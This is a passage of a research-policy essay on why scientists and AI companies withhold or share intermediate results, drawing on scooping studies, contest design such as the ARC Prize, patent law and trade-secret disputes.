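The share of citations a scientist expects to lose by coming second could change her choice if early sharing also brings her collaborators or useful advice. Suppose that Ana and Ben are equally able, the steps are equally hard, and the first paper on the final result will get 100 citations and the first paper on the earlier step 30. If Ana expects to lose 59% of the citations by coming second, withholding the step is worth about 6 citations more to her than sharing it. If she expects to lose 21%, the advantage is about 2. Advice worth 4 citations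 would then persuade Ana to share if she is well informed and expects the 21% loss, but not if she is pessimistic and expects the 59% loss.

### Rushed results

Fear of rivals also affects the quality of what scientists publish. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the same archive, which records objective measures of quality such as how finely the data resolve a protein's structure. They measured each structure's promise by predicting its citations from facts known before the work began, including the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. The most promising structures were 60% more likely to be in a race than the least promising. Scientists also finished the most promising structures over two months faster, and the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

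To allow for the possibility that promising proteins are harder to work on, Hill and Stein compared ordinary laboratories with government-funded groups whose task is to fill gaps in the archive, and which publish papers on only about 20% of their structures. Those groups spent slightly longer on promising proteins. The quality of their structures also declined for these proteins, but less steeply than in ordinary laboratories. Hill and Stein attribute the difference of 0.4 standard deviations to competition. They consider this a cautious estimate because the government-funded groups may also compete a little.

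Later teams made up most of the lost quality, but they usually had to start again with new crystals, at about $120,000 a structure. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion. Haste does less harm when others can build on the rushed work. If an ornithologist publishes a survey of 350 species instead of 700, for example, someone else can add the rest. AI research includes both kinds of work. Anyone can correct a few lines of published code, but a badly designed training run may have to be restarted from scratch.

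An experiment supports the claim that competition causes the haste. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists how long they would take to finish an imaginary project, telling some that a rival was probably working on it and others that nobody was. Those told of a rival planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others, and planned slightly fewer checks. Among 8,237 researchers in fields from ecology to social psychology, those told of a rival planned to finish sooner in every field and to do fewer checks in nearly all of them. These are stated intentions, and fewer than a tenth of the scientists contacted replied, but participants were randomly assigned to hear about a rival.

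The experiment supports Heesen's warning that giving credit for being first rewards haste. A scientist who fears a rival may therefore withhold a partial result until it is publishable, then publish it without making sure it is sound.

### Computer scientists and mathematicians

Almost all of this evidence comes from biology, and other fields have different habits. Jerry Thursby and colleagues surveyed more than 7,100 academics in nine fields for a 2018 paper. According to Georgia Tech's *Letting the Cat Out of the Bag*, 67% had disclosed findings before formal publication. The share was highest among mathematicians (78%) and lowest among computer scientists (43%), with engineers at 56%.

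About three-quarters of biologists had disclosed results early, which can be consistent with the refusals in genetics. *Specific and General Information Sharing Among Academic Scientists* (Haeussler, Jiang and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes between giving data to one colleague and reporting results to everyone, and a biologist who describes a finding at a conference may still refuse to send a colleague the cells.

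Most academics who disclosed early wanted feedback. Others wanted to claim credit, find collaborators or discourage rivals from working on the same problem. Mathematicians and computer scientists also disclosed to attract people to related problems. Marie Thursby, one of the researchers, suggested that results in these fields may be more modular, so that others can build on a piece of work and still tell who did what. That would make credit easier to assign, which should favour sharing.

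Scientists also varied in when they disclosed their work. Fewer than 7% did so at the conceptual stage, the earliest, when staying silent doesn't count as withholding. About 40% typically waited until they were sure of a result but had not yet submitted a paper.

Thursby and colleagues attribute the differences between fields to norms, competition and commercial interests. Physics World's *Most researchers disclose their results before publication* reports that the academics who shared least were the most worried about scooping, as in Hong and Walsh's survey. Some publishers forbid early disclosure, so some researchers may withhold results just to follow the rules. Commercial interests could explain why engineers and computer scientists share less than mathematicians, and why biologists in medical schools were a little more reluctant than those elsewhere. But fields differ in many ways, so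 comparing them can't separate these causes.

The low figure for computer scientists may partly reflect that they often publish mainly at conferences with short review times, which leaves less time to disclose results before publication. The figure also predates the recent growth of preprints in AI. *Everyone Else Does It* (Price, 2025) describes interviews with computing academics who connected preprints with the huge number of papers, competition for jobs, frequent scooping and flawed peer review. Fear of scooping seems to make these researchers publish sooner, whereas 80% of the structural biologists in Hill and Stein's survey rarely or never circulated their findings before journal publication.

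No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked machine-learning researchers how often they withhold results and why, as the genetics surveys did. Preprint counts can't supply this information. A researcher who posts a paper the day it is finished may have kept an intermediate result secret for a year, and the counts exclude results that companies never publish.

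## Prizes and contests

Contests offer evidence about AI researchers that surveys do not yet provide, because organisers state in advance what they will pay for and record what each team submits. Organisers can also set the rewards deliberately.

Banerjee and colleagues point out that a winner-take-all prize leads teams to withhold their earlier steps. An organiser may therefore want to move some of the money to those steps. With two equally able teams and two equally hard steps, an organiser with $900,000 would have to put at least $300,000 of it on the first step to make publishing that step worthwhile. With ten such teams, about $82,000 would be enough.

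A milestone reward leads to disclosure only if the organiser requires publication in return. Otherwise, a team can win money for a high score and keep its method secret. Many contests therefore pay only teams that release their methods. If this condition applies only at the end, rivals learn the method too late to use it in the contest.

Most AI contests have a public leaderboard, which shows each team's best score but not its method. This encourages teams to reveal progress early, since they get visible, dated credit for it. But a team can hold back its best entry until the last day.

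### When an organiser should hide a success

Revealing contestants' progress can also discourage them. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) studies a contest in which nobody knows at the start whether the innovation is possible. The organiser wants one success and decides how to divide a fixed prize and whether to announce successes as they happen. Contestants who see no success from anyone gradually conclude that the task is impossible, and stop.

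Suppose that Ana and Ben both think there is a 50% chance that the innovation is feasible. If it is, a period's work gives each of them a two-in-three chance of success. A period's work costs 8, the prize is 100, and there are two periods. Both work in the first period and fail. If Ana knows only about her own failure, she lowers her estimate to 25%. In a public contest, she also sees that Ben failed and lowers it to 10%. Another period's work is then worth 4.4 to her if Ben carries on and 6.7 if he gives up. Both amounts are less than the cost of 8, so she stops, and Ben stops for the same reason.

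Now suppose the organiser announces nothing until the end, then divides the prize equally among everyone who has succeeded. Ana knows there is a 1 in 6 chance that Ben has already succeeded. If he has, the innovation is certainly feasible, and she can still earn half of the prize. This possibility raises the value of another period's work to 9.3, so she keeps working, and so does Ben if he has also failed. The chance of at least one success rises from 44% to 49%, and the maximum is 50%.

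| Contest | Value to Ana of a second period's work | Does she carry on? |
|---|---|---|
| Public, first success takes the whole prize | 4.4 | No |
| Public, equal shares | 4.4 | No |
| Hidden, first success takes the whole prize | 3.7 | No |
| Hidden, equal shares | 9.3 | Yes |

Hiding successes doesn't help by itself, because Ana then worries that Ben has already taken the prize. Sharing the prize in a public contest doesn't help either, because she still learns that Ben failed.

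Halac and colleagues prove that, among public and hidden contests, the best is either a public one in which the first contestant to succeed wins the whole prize or a hidden one in which those who succeed share it equally. The hidden contest is better if the innovation is valuable enough. If the organiser can also reveal some successes and not others, and an earlier success never earns less than a later one, the best design is to share the prize equally and make an announcement only when a set number of contestants have succeeded.

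These results apply to announcing a success, not to releasing the method behind it. Contestants in the model can't build on one another's work, and the organiser has no use for a second success. The model is a good reason to be careful with leaderboards in speculative projects, but it is little help in deciding whether to publish code that would save everyone else months of work.

Halac and colleagues cite a study by Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, which found that the organiser of a two-stage contest can gain by hiding first-stage results. They also cite Choi, who noted in 1991 that a competitor's early success can encourage others by making their own efforts look more likely to succeed.

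### An experiment with shared code

In *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) ran the same contest under different rules to find out what happens when contestants can reuse one another's intermediate work. They recruited 733 people from 69 countries through TopCoder, a platform for programming contests. About 44% were professionals and the rest were students. The task, set by Harvard Medical School, was to write a faster and more accurate program for comparing and labelling genetic sequences. Participants had two weeks, and an automatic test scored each program they submitted.

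Boudreau and Lakhani ranked the participants by skill and randomly assigned one of each successive three to each group. In the final-only group, participants could see one another's scores during the contest, but not one another's code until the end. In the intermediate group, the platform immediately showed everyone the code of every submission. In the mixed group, the platform hid the code for the first week and then released all of it.

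The final-only group's prizes went to the five best entries each week. The intermediate group had the same budget of $1,000 a week, but half of it went to the people whose code the winners said they had drawn on.

| | Final-only disclosure | Mixed | Intermediate disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 245 | 244 | 244 |
| People who submitted anything | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
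| Times someone opened another's code | 0 | 654 | 1,359 |
| Distinct approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best score (out of 100) | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Score needed to be in the top tenth | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Median score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

Open code reduced participation. In the intermediate group, 14% entered, compared with 19% of the final-only group, and those who did made three submissions each instead of seven. They also reported working 10 hours on average instead of 14, though only 60% answered that question. Boudreau and Lakhani attribute this to weaker incentives, since contestants gain less from their work when others can copy it. Submissions may also have fallen partly because people who can read other people's code have less to learn from testing their own.

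The best programs were nevertheless much better in the intermediate group. Thirty of its 33 entrants read other people's code, opening 34 submissions each on average, and the leading scores rose together as people improved on one another's work. However, the median score was slightly lower than in the final-only group.

Boudreau and Lakhani ran each version only once, to keep the groups large, so chance events could have affected a whole group. This is somewhat less of a concern because the mixed group's results for entry, submissions, approaches and best score all lie between those of the other two. Boudreau and Lakhani warn that sharing code might not produce better solutions to other problems.

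The experiment also measured the effects of compulsory sharing, not who would share voluntarily. In the intermediate group, the platform displayed every program submitted for scoring, so anyone who wanted to keep an idea secret had to develop it without a score.

### Reuse and herding

Sharing code saves work, but it tends to draw everyone towards the same approach. Suppose ten teams search independently and each has a 10% chance of finding a better approach than the current one. The chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. If the leader publishes and seven teams switch to refining the leader's code, that chance falls to 27%. The group then improves the current approach faster but is more likely to miss a better one. Boudreau and Lakhani give the example of aircraft landing gear, for which engineers pursued at least four approaches before settling on retractable wheels.

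Three experts classified each program in the experiment by which of ten basic techniques it combined. Submissions in the intermediate group were more concentrated on a few combinations, and all of them used approaches whose best score in the experiment was above the median, apparently because participants had seen what worked and copied it.

The intermediate group tried 30% fewer approaches, partly because it made 69% fewer submissions. It tried more approaches per submission. If organisers could get as many people to enter, and to work as hard, as when code is secret, much of the lost variety might return.

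Immediate sharing is most useful when people already know which general approach is best and need to refine it. When they don't, an organiser could keep methods secret for a while and then release them all. The mixed group worked this way, and it tried almost as many approaches as the final-only group and achieved a better top score. One trial is not much evidence, but several AI contests also alternate between private work and periodic release.

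### The Netflix Prize and the Vesuvius Challenge

In October 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to the first team to predict customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own software. Until a team did so, the leading team could win a $50,000 progress prize each year if it had improved enough and published its method. BellKor, a team from AT&T's research laboratories, won the progress prize in 2007 with an improvement of 8.43%. It won again in 2008 with an Austrian team, reaching 9.44%, and another merger formed the team that won the $1 million in 2009. A rival coalition matched the winning score but submitted its entry twenty minutes later.

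The Netflix Prize's progress prize was a twentieth of its final prize. If the remaining work was as hard as the work already done, any team with more than 5% of the field's ability would have done better in cash terms to keep its method secret. BellKor almost certainly had more than that, yet it published. Its members also gained scientific credit from publishing, which may have mattered more to them than the cash, and their employer, AT&T, did not depend on film recommendations for its income.

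Some Netflix Prize contestants shared methods without payment. In December 2006 a programmer using the name Simon Funk, then near the top of the leaderboard, explained on a blog how to represent each film and each viewer as a short list of numbers and predict ratings from them. Many teams adopted the technique. Other methods stayed in use because the winning teams blended more than a hundred models and so had a reason to recruit people with unusual ones.

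Netflix benefited most from a partial result. It used two algorithms from BellKor's 2007 entry but never adopted the complete winning system, because the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work. If Netflix had paid only for the final result, it might have had to wait two more years for those two algorithms.

The Vesuvius Challenge, which began in March 2023, offered $700,000 for using X-ray scans to read four passages of an unopened papyrus scroll that the eruption of Vesuvius had carbonised in AD 79. During the year the organisers also rewarded intermediate steps, with many smaller prizes for tools and findings that contestants released publicly.

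One contestant, Casey Handmer, noticed a faint crackled texture in the scans where there was ink, and told the others. Luke Farritor, a student, trained a model to find more of it and won $40,000 in October 2023 for finding the first letters. Farritor then teamed up with Youssef Nader and Julian Schilliger, who had also won smaller prizes, and they won the grand prize.

Boyer expected researchers to bundle small steps. Small, frequent prizes discourage this, because a contestant who can earn a few thousand dollars for a tool this month has less reason to save it. But the organisers of the Vesuvius Challenge also paid staff to trace the papyrus layers and shared the results with all contestants, so the prizes were not the only reason for the rapid progress.

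### The ARC Prize

The ARC Prize pays only teams that release their code. Its contests use visual puzzles devised by the AI researcher François Chollet, in which a program must work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. In 2024 the team MindsAI had the highest score, 55.5%, but received no prize because it declined to publish its method. The first prize of $25,000 went to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5% and released their code.

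The rule therefore failed to get the best solution disclosed, but it did get one almost as good. This outcome is likely when several teams have similar scores. If MindsAI had been thirty points ahead, its refusal to disclose would have been a much greater loss to everyone else.

MindsAI later accepted the terms. The 2025 contest used a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, and attracted 1,455 teams, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). NVARC won with a score of 24%. MindsAI, by then part of Tufa Labs, came third with 12.6%, and ARC Prize lists its entry among those with open code.

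Another team, Giotto.ai, led a 2025 ARC Prize leaderboard with 27.08% but is not among the paid winners. This need not mean that it refused to publish, since the prizes depended on private puzzles and other teams' scores also changed.

The 2026 rules give teams less opportunity to withhold their code after seeing their scores. According to ARC Prize, teams must release their code before they receive official scores on the private puzzles. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set aside $275,000 for the highest scores and another $275,000 for the best written account of a solution. The second sum rewards disclosure directly, because a team can earn it only by explaining what it did.

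A separate track, ARC-AGI-3, tests agents in small games whose rules they have to discover. It also offered prizes for code released during the contest. In ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*, the best team to release its code by 30 June could win $25,000, with an equal prize at the end of September. The top final score would earn $40,000, and a perfect score would earn a further $700,000.

Whether a team should accept such a prize depends on the chance of a perfect score. Suppose the work done by June is as hard as the remaining work. If nobody expects a perfect score, any team with less than about 62% of the field's ability gains by publishing, but if everyone expects the winner to achieve one, only teams with less than about 3% do. So a very large final prize can undo the effect of a milestone reward.

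ARC Prize reports that Tufa Labs was one of the winners in June with an agent called the Duck, which it described publicly. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs still won the track in December, with 72.56%. It evidently kept its lead despite disclosing early, though nobody knows how much further ahead it would have been if it had kept its code secret.

On ARC-AGI-2, the winning score rose from 24% to 91.25% in a year, and all the winning solutions are open. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85% and shared a $150,000 bonus. The published rules had promised it to the first eligible solution to reach that score. The two tracks together attracted 8,466 teams, so requiring publication doesn't keep everyone away.

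The models available to contestants also improved greatly, so the open code may not explain all of this progress. Tufa Labs attributed the Duck's gains to better base models and the ability to process images, not to hand-built tools. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. It used an openly available language model, which Frieder compressed to fit the permitted hardware and trained further. Frieder concludes that many choices contributed to the result and no single one explains it.

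None of these organisers ran the same contest with and without its publication rule, so the cases can't show how much the rule increased sharing. They also don't show who stayed away. Teams that enter an open contest may be the ones that would have published anyway, and a company that objects to the rule usually doesn't enter. Boudreau and Lakhani's experiment avoids this problem by assigning people at random, but its participants competed for a few hundred dollars and had no business to protect.

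### When a secret is worth more than the prize

A frontier AI company may lose far more by disclosing a result than any of these contests pays. Suppose a new training method would bring it $100 million in extra profit before competitors found the method for themselves. A prize of $700,000 would cover less than 1% of that. Testing a model can also cost more than the smaller prizes pay. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the run in which the model scored 62.7% in September 2026 cost $26,000. First prize at a milestone is slightly less than that.

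Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, using software that lets it carry its reasoning over from one move to the next, but that the $700,000 prize remains unclaimed. This does not prove that OpenAI preferred secrecy to the money, because contest entries have to run without internet access, which excludes models that a company offers only through its own servers. To enter, OpenAI would have had to hand over a version of the model as well as the code around it.

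The objection is convincing for a frontier company's most valuable methods, but less so for companies that earn their money in other ways. AT&T could publish its work on film ratings with little harm to its business. The 2025 ARC Prize winners, NVARC, worked for Nvidia, which sells the chips that others use to run AI models and may gain when good methods spread. Prize money can also be large for individuals and small teams. Yi-Chia Chen, who won the ARC-AGI-2 track in 2026, received roughly $450,000.

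Governments could also offer much larger prizes. Halac and colleagues note that in 2011 US Senator Bernie Sanders proposed funds for medical innovation prizes worth 0.57% of US economic output, then over $80 billion. Prizes of that size could compete with the profits from keeping a result secret, but they would be hard to set. A company knows much better than the government what its secret is worth, so the government would either overpay or be refused.

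A cheaper option is to pay outsiders to find and publish an equivalent of the secret result. This can reduce the secret's value whether or not its owner cooperates. Four teams have now released programs that score above 85% on ARC-AGI-2, so a private method for solving those puzzles is worth much less than it was a year ago.

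## Patents, trade secrets and state secrecy

A government that offers a prize has to guess what an invention is worth. A patent avoids this problem by giving the inventor an exclusive right to the invention, so the inventor earns whatever customers will pay for it. Gallini and Scotchmer (2002), in *Intellectual Property*, consider this the most important advantage of such rights. Patents also require disclosure, so they could in principle lead AI companies to reveal results they now keep secret.

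### The patent bargain

To get a patent, an inventor files an application that explains the invention well enough for a specialist to make and use it. In most countries, the patent office publishes the application 18 months later. An examiner compares the invention with the prior art, meaning everything already public, to decide whether it is new and not obvious. If the office grants the patent, the owner can stop others from using the invention, usually until 20 years after filing.

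This right can make it safe to disclose a partial result. Suppose Ana and Ben are again equally able and face two equally hard steps, and only the second earns money. Without patents, if Ana solves the first step before Ben, she does better to withhold it. Now suppose whoever solves the first step can patent it, and whoever solves the second must pay the patent's owner a share of the reward. If the share is at least a third, Ana does at least as well by patenting and disclosing the step immediately. With a reward of 100 and a share of a third, she expects about 67 either way. Disclosing gives up her lead, but she gets paid if Ben uses her work to win, and she avoids the risk that he patents the step first and she has to pay him.

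Gans, Murray and Stern (2013), in *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge*, reach a similar conclusion about companies whose scientists want to publish. Many scientists accept lower pay in return for the right to publish, which gives companies a reason to allow it. Publishing is most common in industries with strong patents, such as pharmaceuticals, even though companies there have more to protect. A patent limits what competitors can do with a paper, so a company can often patent its research and still let its scientists publish it.

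However, inventors also have a reason to stay silent until they have filed, because an earlier disclosure by anyone, including the inventor, can rule out a patent. US law gives inventors a year to file after their own disclosure, but European law makes almost no such allowance. A company that wants protection in both places therefore has to keep its scientists from presenting a result until its lawyers have filed. Filing doesn't oblige the company to publish a paper, so competitors may learn nothing until the application itself is published, typically 18 months later.

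Some companies publish results they don't intend to patent, because publication can stop a rival from patenting the same thing. *Publish or Perish* calls this preemptive publication. Lichtman, Baker and Kraus (2000), in *Strategic Disclosure in the Patent System*, argue that the tactic can suit a company that is behind in a race. The publication adds to the prior art, so the leader may have to make a bigger advance to qualify for a patent, which gives the company that is behind more time to catch up. However, the leader could also learn from the publication.

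### Strict novelty rules and small steps

The patent office's standard for novelty determines whether a company can earn anything from a small step alone. Scotchmer and Green (1990), in *Novelty and Disclosure in Patent Law*, compared a weak standard with a strict one. Under a strict standard, a company cannot patent a small step, so it keeps the step secret and continues its research. Under a weak standard, it can patent the step, which shows competitors how to do it and can speed up the next one.

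Scotchmer and Green cautiously favour the weak standard for this reason, but a company will still keep the small step as a trade secret if its lead is worth more than a patent on that step. Disclosure also reduces the profit a company can expect from getting ahead, which may discourage it from starting the research.

Whether a company withholds a partial result depends partly on who gets the patent when two companies apply for the same invention. Until 2013, US law favoured whoever had invented it first, so a company could withhold a step and later use dated records to show that it was first. The law now favours whoever files first, which makes waiting riskier.

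Hopenhayn and Squintani (2016), in *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure*, warn that this fear can make companies file too early. In their model, an invention becomes more valuable while its inventor works on it privately, but the threat of a rival's patent cuts that work short. They fitted the model to the US seed industry of the late 1980s and found that the best research time for society was 43% longer than the actual time. Weaker patents could have increased the benefit to society by 46%, mostly by reducing the number of competing companies. Like rushed research, early filing does less harm when others can easily improve on the result.

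### Publishing US patents after 18 months

A change in US law let researchers measure the effects of earlier disclosure. Before the change, the US patent office kept applications secret until it granted a patent, which took about three and a half years on average in 2000. It never published failed applications. The American Inventors Protection Act required it to publish most applications after 18 months, starting with those filed on 29 November 2000. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had opposed the requirement in a letter to the Senate, arguing that it would harm inventors and reduce the flow of inventions.

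Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022) tested this prediction in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, using 316,563 US applications filed between 1998 and 2003 that each had a European "twin" for the same invention. The European office had always published applications after 18 months, so the twins show what would have happened to the US patents without the new law. Under the new law, publication came about two years earlier on average. Hegde and colleagues lowered this estimate to a year and a half in the 2023 journal version.

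After the change, later patents cited the US applications 14.7% more often over ten years, and the first citations came at least 25% sooner. Companies did not cite their own patents significantly more often, which is consistent with the extra citations coming from people learning about other companies' work. Very similar inventions became less alike and applicants abandoned fewer applications, which suggests that companies were duplicating less of one another's research.

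The laureates' fears don't appear to have come true. US patenting rose by about 6%, and research spending increased at the companies whose patent publication the law had sped up most. An extra 16 months of acceleration was associated with a 4% increase in that spending. Applicants who sought no foreign patent could opt out of early publication, but about 85% of them allowed it. *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* (Hegde and Luo, 2018) found that companies in the biomedical industry became more likely to license an invention before the patent was granted. Early publication can therefore help inventors find customers, although it can also inform competitors.

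These results probably understate the effect of disclosure, because the European Patent Office was already publishing the same inventions. But they apply only to inventions that someone had chosen to patent. The law also let owners claim royalties for use between publication and grant if the granted claims were substantially the same as the published ones. Companies that disclose a training method without a patent would have no such protection.

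### Genes under Celera's contracts

Protecting a result can also slow the work that builds on it, as happened with the human genome. The public Human Genome Project, which released its data within a day, was competing with a private company, Celera. Celera published a draft in 2001 and then stopped sequencing. It used contracts, not patents, to protect the genes that only it had sequenced. Anyone could look at the data, and academics could use it for non-commercial research, but nobody could pass it on. Companies needed a licence to sell anything based on it. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, even though they knew the public project would sequence the same genes by 2003. Celera's head, Craig Venter, said they "didn't want to wait for it."

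*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010) compares 1,682 Celera genes with others sequenced in the same year. By 2009, Celera's genes had an average of 1.2 publications each, compared with 2.1 for the others, and 3% were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4%. Some of this gap arose because the public project had sequenced the most promising genes first. After allowing for how much scientists had already written about each gene, Williams estimated that Celera's intellectual property protection had reduced later research and products by 20% to 30%.

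Two further tests support this estimate. Publications about a gene increased in the first year after it became freely available and stayed higher. Williams also compared the 1,047 Celera genes that the public project sequenced in 2002 with the 635 it sequenced in 2003. Earlier research on a gene didn't predict which year it would be sequenced, so the comparison is close to a random one. Scientists eventually published about both groups at a similar rate, but knowledge of the 2003 group remained behind for years. The data are consistent with a permanent loss of one year's research.

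In theory, Celera and a company with an idea for a test should have agreed on a licence that benefited both. But if the company developed the test before negotiating, it would already have spent its money, and Celera could demand most of the profit. A company that foresaw this might not develop the test. Agreeing on a licence beforehand would avoid the problem, but only 23% of licences in chemicals and pharmaceuticals were settled that early.

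Celera's contracts may still have been worthwhile overall. Its entry prompted the public project to aim to finish in 2003 instead of 2005, and Celera might not have entered without the prospect of selling its data. Williams suggests that a government could have had both Celera's entry and open access to its data by paying the company to release the genes.

Patents on genes seem to have done less harm than Celera's contracts. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation*, compared successful and unsuccessful patent applications and found no important effect on later research or investment. This is possibly because anyone may copy and share the text of a patent, whereas Celera's contracts forbade sharing the data. AI companies that sell access to a model under restrictive terms are more like Celera than a patent owner.

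### Secrecy orders in the Second World War

Governments can also forbid disclosure. In July 1940, the US Congress authorised the patent office to keep an invention secret, and to withhold the patent, if publication might harm national defence. Inventors could not appeal, and from 1941 they could face two years in prison for disclosing the invention. The office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders, covering roughly one in 25 applications, on subjects from radar to synthetic rubber. It cancelled nearly all of them on 30 November 1945.

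*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) uses this sudden end to measure the effects of secrecy. Gross compared inventions that were secret for longer with those that were secret for less time, because secret inventions were more important than average and comparing them with other inventions would be misleading. A secrecy order on an application from 1940 or 1941 delayed the patent by about two and a half years on average, while an order on one from 1945 hardly delayed it at all.

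Among companies outside the government's wartime research programme, secret inventions from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940, which were kept secret for longer, after allowing for differences between technologies and years. Inventions that officials considered for secrecy but did not make secret show no such pattern. The longer secrecy seems to have prevented a generation of follow-up inventions, mostly ones that would have come three or four years later. The difference then faded, so the secret ideas were delayed but not lost. Gross found no effect for companies inside the research programme, which could get permission to share secret work with military suppliers. Sharing results with a limited group may therefore avoid some of the harm from secrecy.

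Companies with a high proportion of inventions under secrecy orders also became less likely to patent in the same fields after the war, an effect that lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest for small companies without a government customer. They may have shifted to trade secrets, but Gross considers it more likely that they did less research, because that shift should have been more common among large companies.

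The secrecy orders achieved their purpose. New technical words from the secret patents became more common in books and other patents only in 1945, when the orders were ending. The US government can still issue such orders, but it issued only 1,171 among 5.8 million applications between 2005 and 2015. It has also considered extending them to protect economic security. If it did so for AI, companies could avoid the risk of an order by not applying for patents, and the public would then learn even less.

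### When a trade secret is worth more

A company tends to prefer a trade secret when outsiders can't work out a method from the product, when the method will soon be out of date, or when a patent would be hard to get or enforce. Suppose a method is worth $5 million a month to a company as long as competitors don't use it, and becomes obsolete after two years. A patent would become public and take effect after 18 months, and the company would then keep its advantage only if it could prove that competitors were copying. The table gives its expected earnings in millions of dollars, before legal costs.

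| Protection | Competitors would never find the method themselves | Competitors would find it after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secret | 120 | 60 |
| Patent, with a 10% chance of proving copying | 93 | 63 |
| Patent, with a 90% chance of proving copying | 117 | 87 |

A patent is most useful for a method that competitors will soon discover and couldn't use without being noticed. If competitors would never discover the method themselves but could copy it unnoticed, patenting it costs the company $27 million. If the method stays useful for less than 18 months, a patent comes too late to help.

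Most training methods are better suited to secrecy than to patents, because a competitor can use them on its own servers without outsiders knowing. Training data also suits secrecy, because a patent can cover a new way of preparing data but not the data itself. A model's architecture, meaning how its parts are arranged, is easier to check if the company releases the model for others to run, but hard to see if customers can reach the model only through the company's servers.

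Patents on AI methods can also be legally doubtful. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox*, a US appeals court ruled in April 2025 that merely applying established machine learning to a new kind of data is not patentable. A new training technique has better prospects. Later that year, the US patent office overturned a ruling that a DeepMind method for training a model on successive tasks was too abstract to patent.

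When legal protection is limited, companies have most reason to hide their biggest advances. Anton and Yao (2004), in *Little patents and big secrets*, point out that competitors learn from a disclosure both how an invention works and how large an advance its owner has made. Their model predicts that companies will disclose small inventions and keep large ones mostly secret. Stronger trade-secret law may also reduce disclosure. In a doctoral thesis, Angenendt found that it considerably reduced the knowledge disclosed in each patent.

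Google both patented and published the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. It filed a first patent application in May 2017, about three weeks before its researchers released the paper *Attention Is All You Need*. The US patent office granted the patent in October 2019. The patent covers a system with an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that produces the output. OpenAI's GPT models used only a decoder, so the patent may not have covered them, although Google later patented a decoder-only version.

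Google's patent on the transformer may have made the company more willing to publish, but it did not preserve Google's lead. Competitors built transformers for years without Google suing them for infringement. Google may have expected a countersuit, since large technology companies often hold patents that their rivals could be infringing, or it may have wanted the patent mainly for defence. A company that saw how much OpenAI gained from the transformer would have reason to keep its next architecture secret.

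### Staff who change employer

Trade secrets often leak when employees leave. "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the transformer, had eight authors, all of whom had left Google by 2023, several to start AI companies. Google kept the patent, but the researchers took their knowledge with them. Even without taking any files, a former employee who remembers that an expensive experiment failed could save a new employer months.

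Employers can protect their secrets with confidentiality agreements and, in some places, contracts that forbid staff to join a competitor. Courts in some US states can also block a move if the employee would inevitably use the old employer's secrets. But California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, doesn't enforce most bans on joining a competitor, and its courts have rejected the inevitable-use argument. A company there usually has to show that someone took or used particular information.

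Holding a rival company responsible for trade secrets taken by departing employees can be difficult. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files before accepting a job at OpenAI, and a judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI there. The next month, xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI's staff to obtain secrets about its Grok models and data centres. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint because it did not adequately allege misconduct by OpenAI itself, but allowed xAI to file a new version.

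Some disputes are about business plans rather than research. Scale AI, which supplies training data, sued its competitor Mercor in September 2025, alleging that a former employee had taken documents about Scale's customers.

The law offers some protection against people who take documents, but much less against those who take only what they remember, because theft is easier to prove when someone has copied files. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had uploaded confidential documents about Google's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account while working with Chinese technology companies.

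### How much secrecy patents could replace

The best argument for patents is that AI secrets don't last. If staff will carry a method to competitors within a year, a company gives up little by patenting it, and may earn licence fees. Patents would also let its researchers publish, which helps with recruitment. Under the US law, earlier publication spread knowledge without any visible loss of research. Companies already patent AI work. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), China leads in the number of AI patents granted, while US patents have more influence.

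One argument against relying on patents to encourage disclosure is that they don't cover much of what AI companies withhold. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training code, dataset sizes, parameter counts or training time for several of their largest models. A new method in the code might qualify for a patent, but the size of a dataset and the knowledge that an approach failed are not inventions. Even when a method qualifies, publication 18 months after filing may come too late to help anyone, and a company that can't detect copying has little reason to apply.

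The second case is more convincing for the leading companies. Patents could plausibly replace secrecy for new architectures in models that others can inspect, and for chips and other hardware that a competitor can take apart. They are unlikely to replace it for training data or for most of the methods that a company uses only on its own servers. Stronger patents might change this a little, but they would also give their owners more power to block later work, and the case of Celera's genes suggests that even two years of such control can do harm.

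## Collaboration, reciprocity and shared rules

Competitors sometimes share results without a prize or a patent because each expects to need the other's help later. Economists describe this situation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. As with Strevens's two research programmes, each side does better by withholding, but both do worse if both withhold than if both share. Competitors who deal with each other only once therefore have no reason to share. If they expect to meet again, each can respond to withholding by withholding its own results, and this threat may keep both sharing.

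### The gain from keeping quiet once

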